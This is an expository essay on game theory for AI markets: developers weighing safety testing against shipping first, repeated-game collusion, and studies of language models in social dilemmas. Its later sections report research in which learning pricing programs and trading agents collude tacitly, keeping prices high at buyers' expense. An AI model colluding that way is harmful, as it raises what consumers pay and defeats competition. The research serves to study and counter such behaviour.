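# Cooperation in Competitive Markets for AI Systems

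## Firms, AI agents and the games they play

Rivals in a market cooperate when each holds back from something that would profit it at the others' expense, expecting the others to hold back too. They often earn more, or run smaller risks, when they all hold back, but each stands to gain by being the one that doesn't. In markets for AI systems, this old problem arises both between the companies that develop AI and between AI agents that act for competing owners.

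The main players among companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable models. A firm that takes longer to check a model for dangerous faults reaches the market later than one that doesn't. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that this pressure can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. OpenAI, where all three worked, repeated the warning in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), its announcement of the paper. The worry now extends to the speed of the whole field. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, argued for pacing, which means advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work. The alternative is racing, or developing capabilities as fast as possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses a formal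 model to study when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over time, such as setting prices or negotiating, on behalf of an owner. The owner is the person or firm whose goals the agent is instructed to serve. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes developers working towards agents that could take an instruction as loose as "turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform" and do the planning and trading themselves. Agents already negotiate supplier contracts and close deals, while companies are still working out how much authority to give them, according to the trade publication PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Retailers disagree about how much access shoppers' agents should have to their websites, and Amazon blocks outside agents, according to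 PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

Firms and AI agents mostly interact in what game theorists call mixed-motive settings, where the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a course text from the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that AI agents don't have to behave like selfish humans, but that developers have financial reasons to make them strategic and hard to exploit.

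### Test or ship

Game theory analyses such settings by specifying what each player can do and how much each player values every possible result. This value, called the player's payoff, need not be money, since a firm may also care about its reputation or about not hurting people. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

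Suppose two AI firms, A and B, have each finished a model. Each must decide whether to test for another month or ship now, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B tests | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A ships** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 5 by shipping. If B ships, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by shipping. So A does better by shipping, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both ship and get 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had tested. Mutual shipping is the only Nash equilibrium. A firm defects if it ships when the other tests, because it departs from the cooperative pattern for a private gain.

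This is the prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment with it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who each do better by confessing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains, only the order of the payoffs matters: defecting alone beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone. Goodwill between the firms does not help if the payoffs stay the same, because even when A is certain that B will test, A gets 5 by shipping and only 3 by testing.

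Players can fall into this trap even when their goals are not sharply opposed. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each picks a quality level from 0 to 7, and the lower of the two is the quality of the service. Both agents care mainly about quality. Each one's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for having picked the lower level, or 2 each if they tie. When both pick 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. The same incentive then leads them from 6 to 5 and eventually to 0, where each agent gets 2 and the public gets a worthless service.

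A real contest between AI firms may not have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage to being first, but they concede that this may be wrong, since latecomers can free-ride on the leader's research and enter a market they understand better. A smaller advantage would reduce the temptation to neglect safety. Mutual recklessness can also bring higher payoffs than mutual care. In a single round of the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe ones get 1 each, so there is no dilemma. The dilemma arises because danger builds up over the race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each in total, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Recklessness therefore leaves both worse off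 once the chance of disaster passes about 13%.

### When testing can hold

Now let liability or lost customers cut the payoff of a firm that ships alone from 5 to 2.5, and leave the other numbers as they were. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and only 2.5 by shipping, so A should test. If B ships, A still gets 0 by testing and 1 by shipping, so A should ship. There are now two Nash equilibria, one where both firms test and one where both ship. Mutual testing has become a cooperative equilibrium: a pattern of play better for all players than unrestrained rivalry, from which no player gains by departing alone. (Repeated dealing can bring about a similar change without any court, because a firm that ships alone today may lose its rival's restraint tomorrow.)

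Game theorists call this game a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a deer only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can catch a hare alone. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) writes that individual rationality conflicts with mutual benefit in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas mutual benefit conflicts with personal risk in the stag hunt. Testing is now the right choice for a firm only if it trusts its rival to do the same.

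If A believes that B will test with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from testing and 2.5*p* + (1 − *p*) from shipping. Testing is better for A only if *p* is above two thirds. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 1.5 from testing and 1.75 from shipping, so it ships. This makes mutual shipping the risk-dominant equilibrium, meaning the one favoured when firms are uncertain about each other's choices.

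The bad equilibrium is also hard to leave. When everyone hunts hare, nobody gains by being the first to stop, and Skyrms shows that a population whose members gradually adopt whatever works best will return to hare hunting after a small disturbance. He finds cooperation more likely in models where hunters can learn whom to hunt with. Stag hunters then come to hunt mainly with one another and do well, and others may copy them. Two AI firms competing for the same customers have less scope for this because neither can choose its rival.

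### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues compare the expected values of cooperating and defecting in the same way, and derive five conditions that favour cooperation. One is high trust, meaning a high probability *p*. The other four change the payoffs, and each lowers the trust a firm needs before testing makes sense. The table applies them one at a time to the stag-hunt version of the example.

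| Condition | Change in the example | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Payoffs as above | 67% |
| Shared upside: more to gain if both cooperate | Both test: 4 instead of 3 | 40% |
| Low exposure: less to lose by cooperating alone | Testing alone: 0.5 instead of 0 | 50% |
| Low advantage: less to gain by defecting alone | Shipping alone: 2 instead of 2.5 | 50% |
| Shared downside: more to lose if both defect | Both ship: 0.5 instead of 1 | 50% |

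One measure can affect several of these at once. Customers who pay extra for a well-tested model raise the payoff of testing whether or not the rival tests. Liability lowers the payoff of shipping in both cases, so the example understated its effect a little by cutting only the 5. Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If A sees that B now has less to gain by shipping, A has more reason to expect B to test, and B can reason likewise about A. Trust can fall in the same way if they have more to gain by shipping.

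The conditions do not all lead to mutual restraint from every starting point. In the first table, shipping alone gives a firm 5. If two untested models on the market would be a disaster that leaves each firm with −1, a firm that expects its rival to ship does better to test (0 rather than −1), but a firm that expects its rival to test still does better to ship (5 rather than 3). In this game, called Chicken, A does better to test only if it puts the chance of B testing below one third, so more trust in B gives A less reason to test. Askell and colleagues note this exception. A shared fear of catastrophe alone may give each firm a reason to leave the testing to the other.

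The same paper doubts that customers, courts and regulators yet change the payoffs enough in AI. It suggests that in established industries such as pharmaceuticals, those forces have made firms bear more of the cost of unsafe products, which is probably why drug companies do not race each other to the bottom on safety. Buyers can rarely judge how safe an AI system is, and developers can struggle to measure it themselves. Much of the harm may fall on people who are not customers, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company responsible could pay. The two-by-two table also gives each firm only two choices, whereas real firms test more or less thoroughly and some may neglect safety without deciding to, so a rival may not be able to tell whether anyone has defected.

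AI agents may not respond to payoffs as the theory supposes. Hadfield and Koh warn that even if an agent is an optimiser, its owner cannot be sure what it is optimising. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models short stories about high-stakes decisions, each built on a simple game and played by a model against itself. The models reached the best joint outcome in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the stag hunts. Results varied widely between models. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus reached that outcome 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. GPT-5.2 reached it in 59% of the prisoner's dilemmas but only 31% of the stag hunts, where cooperation should be easier. When the researchers removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium move, defection, about 91% of the time. These were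 one-off, hypothetical choices, but they suggest that the wording of a situation can affect a language model's choices as much as the incentives do.

### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

In the test-or-ship example, the public benefits if both firms test, because an unsafe model can injure people who had no part in the decision. In other games, cooperation may leave people outside the game worse off, since an outcome counts as cooperative if it is better for the *players*. Askell and colleagues cite price wars as a failure of cooperation among sellers that mostly benefits consumers. Conitzer and Oesterheld, who argue for more cooperative AI, note in a footnote that we generally want firms to compete on price, and that collusion between their pricing algorithms would be a problem.

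A simple example shows how closely the two kinds of cooperation resemble each other. Two companies sell rival AI subscriptions, and serving one more customer costs them nothing. Each sells 12,000 subscriptions a month, minus 2,000 for every dollar of its own price, plus 1,000 for every dollar of its rival's price. If both charge $4, each sells 8,000 and earns $32,000. Neither can earn more by changing only its own price. Moving to $3 or $5, for example, would bring in $30,000. So $4 is the competitive price, the one that results when each seller maximises only its own current profit. If both charge $6, each sells 6,000 and earns $36,000. This is the monopoly price, the one that maximises their combined profit.

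| Monthly profit (A, B) | B charges $6 | B charges $4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges $6** | $36,000, $36,000 | $24,000, $40,000 |
| **A charges $4** | $40,000, $24,000 | $32,000, $32,000 |

The payoffs have the same order as in the first test-or-ship table, with the high price in place of testing. Each seller earns more at $4 whatever the other charges, so in a single month both charge $4 and buyers get the low price. If the sellers found a way to keep the price at $6, together they would earn $8,000 more a month. Buyers would lose far more than that, because they would pay an extra $24,000 for the 12,000 subscriptions still sold, and another 4,000 subscriptions would go unsold.

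The same conditions that help firms keep testing can help sellers keep prices up. If B notices a price cut and matches it at once, A earns $32,000 from cutting instead of $40,000, so it has no reason to cut. This is the low-advantage condition again. Openness about testing would reassure one developer that another is still testing, and openness about prices would reassure a seller that its competitor is still charging $6. Sellers may not even need to talk to each other. Economists use the term tacit collusion for sellers holding prices above the competitive level without any agreement to do so. Hadfield and Koh point to experiments in which independent AI agents repeatedly set prices against each other and ended up above that level.

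## Repeated dealing and the value of future profit

In the examples so far, the firms choose once. If they meet every month, a firm may decide not to defect for fear of losing its rival's restraint, depending on how much it values later profit. Economists call the value a player places on next period's profit, relative to this period's, the discount factor δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. To a firm with a monthly discount factor of 0.9, $100 next month is worth $90 now, and $100 the month after is worth $81. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a 2003 report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, gives δ as 1/(1 + *R*) for a firm that faces no risk and can borrow freely at interest rate *R*. At 5% interest per period, δ is about 0.95.

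### The grim trigger

Suppose A and B face the first test-or-ship table every month, with no known final month. Each plays a grim trigger, which means cooperating until someone defects and never cooperating again. Here, each firm tests until someone ships, then ships every month after that. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that even the firm that shipped first goes on shipping.

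If A keeps testing, it gets 3 every month. In today's terms, that is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If A ships this month, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later month, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

So A should keep testing if 3/(1 − δ) is at least 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5, A gains 2 now by shipping and loses 2 in every later month, and those losses total 2 in today's terms.

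The same steps work for other payoffs. Let *C* be a firm's profit per period when everyone cooperates, *D* its profit in the period when it defects, and *P* its profit in each period of punishment. Cooperation holds if

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *P*)

With payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, the patience threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Mutual testing is a cooperative equilibrium if both firms are at least that patient.

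The two sellers of AI subscriptions each earn $36,000 a month at a price of $6. A seller's most profitable cut is to $4.50, which brings in $40,500 for one month, after which both charge $4 and earn $32,000 each. The formula gives a threshold of 4,500/8,500, or about 0.53. A price of $5 is easier to sustain. Each seller then earns $35,000, the most profitable cut (to $4.25) brings in only $36,125, and the threshold drops to about 0.27. Sellers too impatient to keep the monopoly price may therefore still keep a price well above the competitive one.

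A monthly discount factor of 0.53 is very low, equivalent to an interest rate of almost 90% a month. If patience were all that mattered, two sellers who change prices monthly could nearly always collude.

### More sellers

Adding sellers raises the threshold. Ivaldi and colleagues consider *N* firms that sell the same product at the same cost. Customers buy from whichever is cheapest, so competition drives the price down to cost and profit to zero. Suppose the firms instead all charge the monopoly price and share the monopoly profit *M* equally. Each gets *M*/*N* per period. A firm that undercuts the others by a cent takes practically all of *M* for one period and nothing afterwards. Putting these into the formula gives

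δ ≥ (*M* − *M*/*N*) / (*M* − 0) = 1 − 1/*N*

| Sellers | Lowest discount factor | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% |

A firm in a larger group has more to gain by cheating, because it can take customers from more rivals, and less to lose, because its own share was smaller. The size of the market makes no difference, since *M* cancels out. (Later experiments with language models as sellers vary both patience and the number of sellers.)

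Unequal shares have a similar effect. If there are only two sellers, the one with a fifth of the market needs a discount factor of 0.8, the same as each of five equal sellers. A seller with much lower costs is also hard to deter from undercutting, since it would still make money in a price war.

### When the future is short

The threat of losing future profit can't deter a firm that never expected to earn it. If the market may not continue, a firm should multiply its discount factor by the chance that it does. Three firms need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to cooperate. If each has a discount factor of 0.99 and the market has a 0.95 chance of continuing to the next period, the product is 0.94 and they can cooperate. If one firm may soon win the market for good, and the chance falls to 0.6, the product is 0.59 and they can't, even though they are as patient as before. Two firms could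 still cooperate at 0.59, but not if the chance of continuing were below one half, however patient they were.

Ivaldi and colleagues get this result from a model in which one of two firms may drive the other out with an innovation. They conclude that price collusion should worry competition authorities less in innovative markets. By the same reasoning, mutual restraint on safety would be harder to sustain in those markets. Their model assumes that cheating doesn't change a firm's chance of making the winning innovation. That seems reasonable for price cuts, but an AI developer that skips testing may get closer to winning, which would add to the temptation to cheat.

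Growth has the opposite effect. If profits grow by 20% each period, the 0.59 becomes 0.71, and the three firms can cooperate again. This assumes that no new firms enter the market, which is doubtful because growth attracts them.

Fluctuations in demand make cooperation harder, because firms gain most from cheating when demand is unusually high and the punishment will come when demand is closer to normal. Firms' patience, measured by the discount factor they apply to future profit, can also vary. *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2007) found that collusive prices rise with the average discount factor but fall with its volatility.

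Cooperation is harder to sustain when the end date is known than when it is uncertain. Suppose A and B both know that their last choice will be in December. Nothing they do then can affect later behaviour, so both ship. They know this in November, so neither has any future cooperation to lose, and both ship then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, however long the game and however patient the firms. The argument fails if there is always some chance of another month. It can also fail if the December game has both a good equilibrium and a bad one, because the firms can then play the good one only if both cooperated in November.

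The chance that new rivals will enter also lowers the value of future profit. Ivaldi and colleagues suppose that, in each future period, a newcomer may enter for that period and sell at cost. If one does, the two established firms earn nothing in that period, whether or not either has cheated. If the chance of entry is μ, the threshold is 1/(2 − μ), which rises from 0.5 with no entry to 0.67 with an even chance and approaches 1 as entry becomes certain. Likewise, an AI developer has less reason to hold back so that a rival will too if a third company will probably ship an untested model anyway.

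Slow reactions also help a defector. If two sellers of the same product can change their prices only once a year, one that undercuts the other keeps the whole market for twelve months. The lowest monthly discount factor that sustains collusion is then 0.94, compared with 0.5 when prices can change monthly. The US government used this effect against vaccine makers by buying in bulk, which made each contract more tempting and delayed the next one. In AI races, the corresponding delay is the deployment lag, the time between when a firm builds a model and when rivals can observe it.

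The vitamin cartels of the 1990s provide a test of this reasoning. Roche, a Swiss drug company, conspired with 20 other manufacturers to fix prices in 16 product categories. Managers met every three months to check each other's reported sales against trade statistics. Six of the cartels collapsed in 1994 or 1995, and the other ten lasted until prosecutors intervened. Igami and Sugaya (2021), in *Measuring the Incentive to Collude*, estimated demand and costs in four of these markets and calculated whether each firm would have gained by cheating, given a three-month delay before the others responded. With an annual discount factor of about 0.8, colluding on vitamin C had probably stopped being worthwhile by August 1995, when that cartel collapsed. Colluding on vitamins A and E and beta carotene remained clearly worthwhile until 1999.

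More than 20 Chinese firms had begun making vitamin C by 1995, and growth in demand had slowed. The cartel might have survived either change alone, according to a Stanford article about the research, *Collusion Course* (Blumberg, 2022). Igami and Sugaya's study supports the theory fairly directly, although they had to assume the discount factor rather than measure it. The study also concerns companies that met and made explicit agreements, so it provides little evidence about whether sellers could reach the same prices without talking.

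### Too many equilibria

Repetition makes cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published it. In a typical version, players who are patient enough can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play would produce, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

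In the test-or-ship game, the worst B can do to A is to ship every month, which leaves A with 1. The firms could therefore settle on B always testing while A ships every third month. A would average 3.67 and B only 2, but B would accept this if the alternative were 1. In the subscription market, a seller whose rival gives subscriptions away can still earn $18,000 by charging $3. Two very patient sellers could therefore be stuck charging $2 and earning $20,000 each, for fear of earning even less, although the ordinary competitive price would earn them $32,000.

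The theorem doesn't predict which of these outcomes will occur. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that the theory rules out almost nothing an observer might see over a limited stretch of time, so it is hard to refute from a record of what firms did. The thresholds are more informative when firms fail to meet them. No punishment in the test-or-ship game is harsher than a grim trigger, so firms with a discount factor below 0.5 cannot keep up mutual testing, while firms above it can but may never start.

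To start cooperating, firms must expect the same thing of each other. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that sellers of different products may disagree about what counts as cheating. One seller might see a Christmas promotion or a quality improvement as fair play, while another sees it as an attack. AI developers could similarly disagree about how much testing is enough.

### Price wars when nobody cheated

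The discussion so far has assumed that everyone sees a defection as soon as it happens. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can't. Firms see the market price but not each other's output, and the price can fall either because a firm produced too much or because demand was weak.

Ivaldi and colleagues set out a simpler version, due to the economist Jean Tirole. Two firms sell the same product, and each sees only its own price and sales. In some periods there is no demand. A firm that sells nothing doesn't know whether there were no customers or its rival took them all. If the firms ignored periods without sales, each could undercut the other and have it mistake the lost sales for a lack of demand. So they have to respond to any period without sales by charging the competitive price for some time, and then return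 to the monopoly price. The price war must last long enough to make cheating unprofitable, but no longer, because both firms lose profit while it lasts.

With a discount factor of 0.9, their equations give the following results.

| Chance of no demand in a period | Shortest price war that deters cheating | Share of time spent in price wars |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 periods | 17% |
| 20% | 2 periods | 29% |
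| 30% | 4 periods | 55% |
| 40% | 8 periods | 76% |
| 45% | No length is enough | – |

In this equilibrium neither firm ever cheats, and both can work out that every price war is the result of bad luck. They must still carry out each price war, because a firm that expected to avoid one would start cheating. An outsider who saw prices collapse might conclude that the collusion had failed, but these price wars help sustain it.

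When evidence of cheating is unclear, firms often do best with a severe punishment that they use sparingly. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, showed that firms in Green and Porter's model can do as well as possible with just two levels of output. After each period, the market price determines whether they restart the best available equilibrium or switch to the worst one. Pearce later explained, in a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), that a milder punishment would have to follow a wider range of prices, including many that are poor evidence of cheating. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, extended the idea of switching between extremes to a much broader class of games.

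People may be less forgiving than these models require. In the experiment in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, players colluded more when they could monitor each other, as the theory predicts, but permanent price wars fitted their behaviour better than temporary ones. If firms behave like this, a single misunderstanding could end their cooperation for good. AI developers would run the same risk, since they may be unable to tell whether a rival has skipped tests.

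### Whether firms would carry out the punishment

A threat won't deter a rival if the firm making it would rather not carry it out. The grim trigger passes this basic test of credibility because once each firm expects the other to ship forever, neither gains by going back to testing alone. Harsher threats, such as selling below cost, hurt the firm that carries them out, so that firm must expect some benefit from doing so, like an earlier return to high prices or avoiding punishment itself.

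But firms may be able to talk. Suppose A has shipped once, and under the grim trigger both firms will now get 1 a month forever. A can propose going back to 3 each, and B would gain by agreeing. If A foresaw this, the threat would not have deterred it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore doubt that players would carry out punishments that hurt both sides. They look for equilibria where the players never both prefer to switch to another part of the same plan.

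In the prisoner's dilemma, the solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. After A ships, A must test for a month while B ships. A gets 0 and B gets 5, and then both return to testing. B won't agree to cancel the punishment because it prefers 5 to 3, and A accepts it to regain B's cooperation. One month is enough if the discount factor is at least 0.67, since A gains 2 by cheating and loses 3 a month later. Two months are enough from about 0.58. Van Damme (1989), in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, showed that this kind of punishment can sustain cooperation between patient players. Farrell and Maskin report in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) that it survives renegotiation at exactly the same discount factors as before.

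Rewarding the victim is harder in some markets. When two firms sell the same product, a victim that charges a profitable price gives the cheat a chance to undercut it again. Farrell and Maskin find that patient firms can still share the full monopoly profit, but only if each gets at least nearly a third of it. If the firms choose quantities instead of prices, each needs just over a ninth. So renegotiation mainly threatens collusion between very unequal firms, at least when both are patient.

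A ban on talking could help firms collude if talking makes it easier for them to forgive cheating. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argues that the US law against discussing prices may have had this effect. Small penalties would not stop firms from meeting once to set up a scheme, but might stop them from meeting again to call off a price war.

*Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) casts doubt on this. In its experiment, people played a two-round pricing game where a high price in the first round was worth keeping only if cheating led to low prices in the second. Without communication, collusion soon collapsed. When players could chat freely before the game, collusion fell at first and later recovered. A credible threat to punish cheating made the player who sent it 40% less likely to cheat and the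 player who received it 26% less likely.

Cooper and Kühn then let players chat between the rounds as well, and collusion became more common than in any other version of the experiment. In theory, collusion should have ended, because players would always agree to forgive cheating and so nothing would deter it. Players did punish cheats less with their prices, but those who had been cheated reproached the cheats in the chat, and this seems to have been an effective punishment. It presumably works because people dislike being reproached, so it may not work when software sets the prices.

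## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

People in Cooper and Kühn's experiment colluded best when they could talk, but pricing software can reach high prices without exchanging messages. Economists have studied how this happens mainly with Q-learning, a simple learning method.

### How a Q-learning program sets prices

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of its customers or its rival. It keeps a table of estimates of how much profit each price will bring, now and later, in each situation. In the usual set-up, the situation is just the pair of prices the two sellers charged last period. With 15 possible prices there are 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and 15 prices to choose from in each, so the table has 3,375 cells.

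Each period, the program charges a price, observes its profit and updates the cell for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate α is the weight on the latest experience, and δ is the discount factor.

Suppose the two sellers of AI subscriptions both charged $6 last month, and A's program estimates that charging $4 next would be worth $700,000 in total. It charges $4 while B stays at $6, and A earns $40,000. The best estimate in A's table for the new situation (A at $4, B at $6) is $660,000. With a discount factor of 0.95, this month's result gives a value of 40,000 + 0.95 × 660,000 = $667,000 for the cut. With a learning rate of 0.15, the program therefore lowers its estimate for cutting to $4 from $700,000 to about $695,000. The cut brought in an extra $4,000 this month but led to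 a situation with poor prospects, perhaps because B's program usually responds to a low price with one of its own.

A program that always charged the price with the highest estimate would learn nothing about the others, so it must sometimes explore by picking a price at random. The programmer sets how often it explores. Typically the program chooses every price at random at first and explores less over time.

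Under certain conditions, a single Q-learning program in a stable environment will eventually find the best strategy. That guarantee doesn't hold when two programs learn at the same time, because each one's environment changes as the other learns.

### The founding experiment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such programs compete in a simulated market. The programs sold similar but not identical products, which cost 1 per unit to supply. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92, and the programs chose from 15 prices covering slightly more than that range. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions per experiment and ended each session when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

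They measured the result by the profit gain, which is 0% if the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% if they earn the monopoly profit. The gain averaged 85% in the main experiment. At that level, each seller in the subscription market would earn $35,400 a month instead of $32,000. The researchers also tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, and the average gain stayed between 70% and 90%.

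High prices might only show that the programs had learned badly. To check this, Calvano and colleagues made collusion impossible or irrational. Programs without any memory of past prices, which could not punish a price cut, made only modest gains. So did impatient ones: with a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was 16%. (The threshold for a grim trigger in this market is about 0.4.)

Once the prices had settled, the researchers tested a defection by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period, to whatever level would earn it the most in that period. The other program then cut its price too. Over the next few periods both prices climbed back to where they had been. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

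The programs never learned a grim trigger. Calvano and colleagues explain that the programs explored at random so often that one would soon have set it off and trapped both at low prices. When one program was forced to make a small price cut, both then went even lower before recovering. The researchers took this as a sign of punishment, since a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not be expected to move further away first.

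The table shows how the average profit gain changed when they altered the market.

| Version of the experiment | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers (main experiment) | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 76% |
| Demand varies widely at random | 70% |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 60% |

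The pattern mostly agrees with the theory of repeated games, in which more sellers, unequal costs and uncertainty all make collusion harder. But the programs still colluded fairly well with four sellers, whereas Calvano and colleagues note that early laboratory studies almost never found tacit collusion among that many people.

### Whether the programs really punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. They too found high prices, on average about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They also found that a price war followed a forced price cut. A one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

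They then switched learning off and calculated the most profitable way to play against each program, allowing for any sequence of prices. These plans raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the pairs, at least one program could have earned more this way. So the response to a price cut deters a seller from cutting once and then returning to its old strategy, but not one that plans several moves ahead. Calvano and colleagues had found that their programs lost only about 0.2% of profit on average by not responding optimally. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret that earlier figure as a test of single departures only, which would explain the difference.

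Other tests suggest that the programs have no general rule for punishing cheats. When the researchers forced a program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, its rival reacted much as it had to a cut, lowering its own price from about 1.78 to 1.51 before raising it again. In nine out of ten pairs, the programs would return to the same prices (or the same cycle of prices) from any starting point, so their return after a cut isn't evidence of a special response to cheating. When the researchers matched each program with a hand-written grim trigger that began by cooperating, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation.

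The audit covers only one market and one discount factor. It does not refute the earlier finding that impatient programs collude much less, which is hard to explain if the rival's reaction doesn't matter. These reactions probably help keep prices high when programs try simple price cuts while exploring. But high prices could also persist because neither program ever tries the plans that would beat the other.

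### High prices from poor learning

Programs can keep prices high without punishment. Suppose that A's and B's programs have no memory and choose only between $4 and $6. Early in training, both happened to try $4 in the same months and $6 in the same months. Each recorded a profit of $32,000 for $4 and $36,000 for $6, so each now charges $6. A would earn $40,000 by charging $4 while B charged $6, but its program never tries this and so has no record of the higher profit. Two identical programs that always tried the same prices in the same months would end up charging $6 every time.

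A's program could avoid the mistake if it knew enough about demand to work out what it would have earned at $4 while B charged $6. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research showing that programs can sustain prices near the monopoly level when they learn only from the prices they charge, but set competitive prices when they also update their estimates for prices they did not charge. The same paper warns that tests that look for punishment can miss high prices of this kind.

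*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) found both routes in a simulated financial market. A few speculators know what an asset is worth. If they all trade heavily on this knowledge, they move the price towards the true value and compete away their profit, so they earn more as a group by trading cautiously. Other traders place random orders, which the researchers call noise.

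When there was little noise and prices reflected the asset's value only loosely, Q-learning speculators learned a strategy like the one in Green and Porter's model. They traded cautiously until the price moved too far from its usual level, then aggressively for a while. Dou and colleagues prove that no such strategy can sustain collusion between rational traders in noisier markets, but the programs still traded cautiously there.

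They did so because bad luck had a more lasting effect than good luck on what they learned. An aggressive trade has more variable results than a cautious one. If an aggressive trade does badly by chance, the program lowers its estimate of the trade's profit and stops using it, so the estimate stays too low. If the trade does well by chance, the program keeps using it and later results correct the estimate, though further bad luck may then lead the program to drop it. Over time, the programs discard aggressive trades that would have been profitable. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of learned punishment. In Rogelberg's *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* (2025), Dou told Fortune, "They just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal."

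In their simulations, more random exploration made little difference to collusion by mistake. The learning rate mattered more, because a program that gives more weight to its latest result overreacts to one unlucky trade. Market noise strengthens collusion by mistake but weakens collusion by punishment, which is the only kind affected by the speculators' patience.

### High prices without threats

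Many economists have held that prices can stay high among competing sellers only if someone threatens to punish price cuts or makes a mistake. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) brought theoretical work on this question to a wider public. The main result comes from *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), and in it neither seller's program contains an explicit threat.

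The first seller, A, installs a no-regret algorithm, a program that in the long run earns at least as much as it would have earned by sticking to any single price against the same rival prices. Such programs are a natural choice for a seller that knows little about its market. The second seller, B, then looks for a profitable way to price against A's program.

Suppose one customer arrives each period, buys from the cheaper seller and will pay up to $10, and the product costs nothing to supply. Ordinary competition would push the price almost to zero. Instead, B ignores everything A does and draws its price at random from a fixed lottery, which gives $10 about 37% of the time and otherwise a price between $3.68 and $10. B sets the odds to give A the following choices.

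| A's price | Chance that A makes the sale | A's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 74% | $3.68 |
| $8 | 46% | $3.68 |
| Just under $10 | 37% | $3.68 |

A gains nothing by charging a low price. If B shifts the odds very slightly towards high prices, A's program will settle on a price just under $10. B then makes the sale the other 63% of the time and also averages $3.68 per period. The customer pays $7.36 on average, or 74% of the monopoly price.

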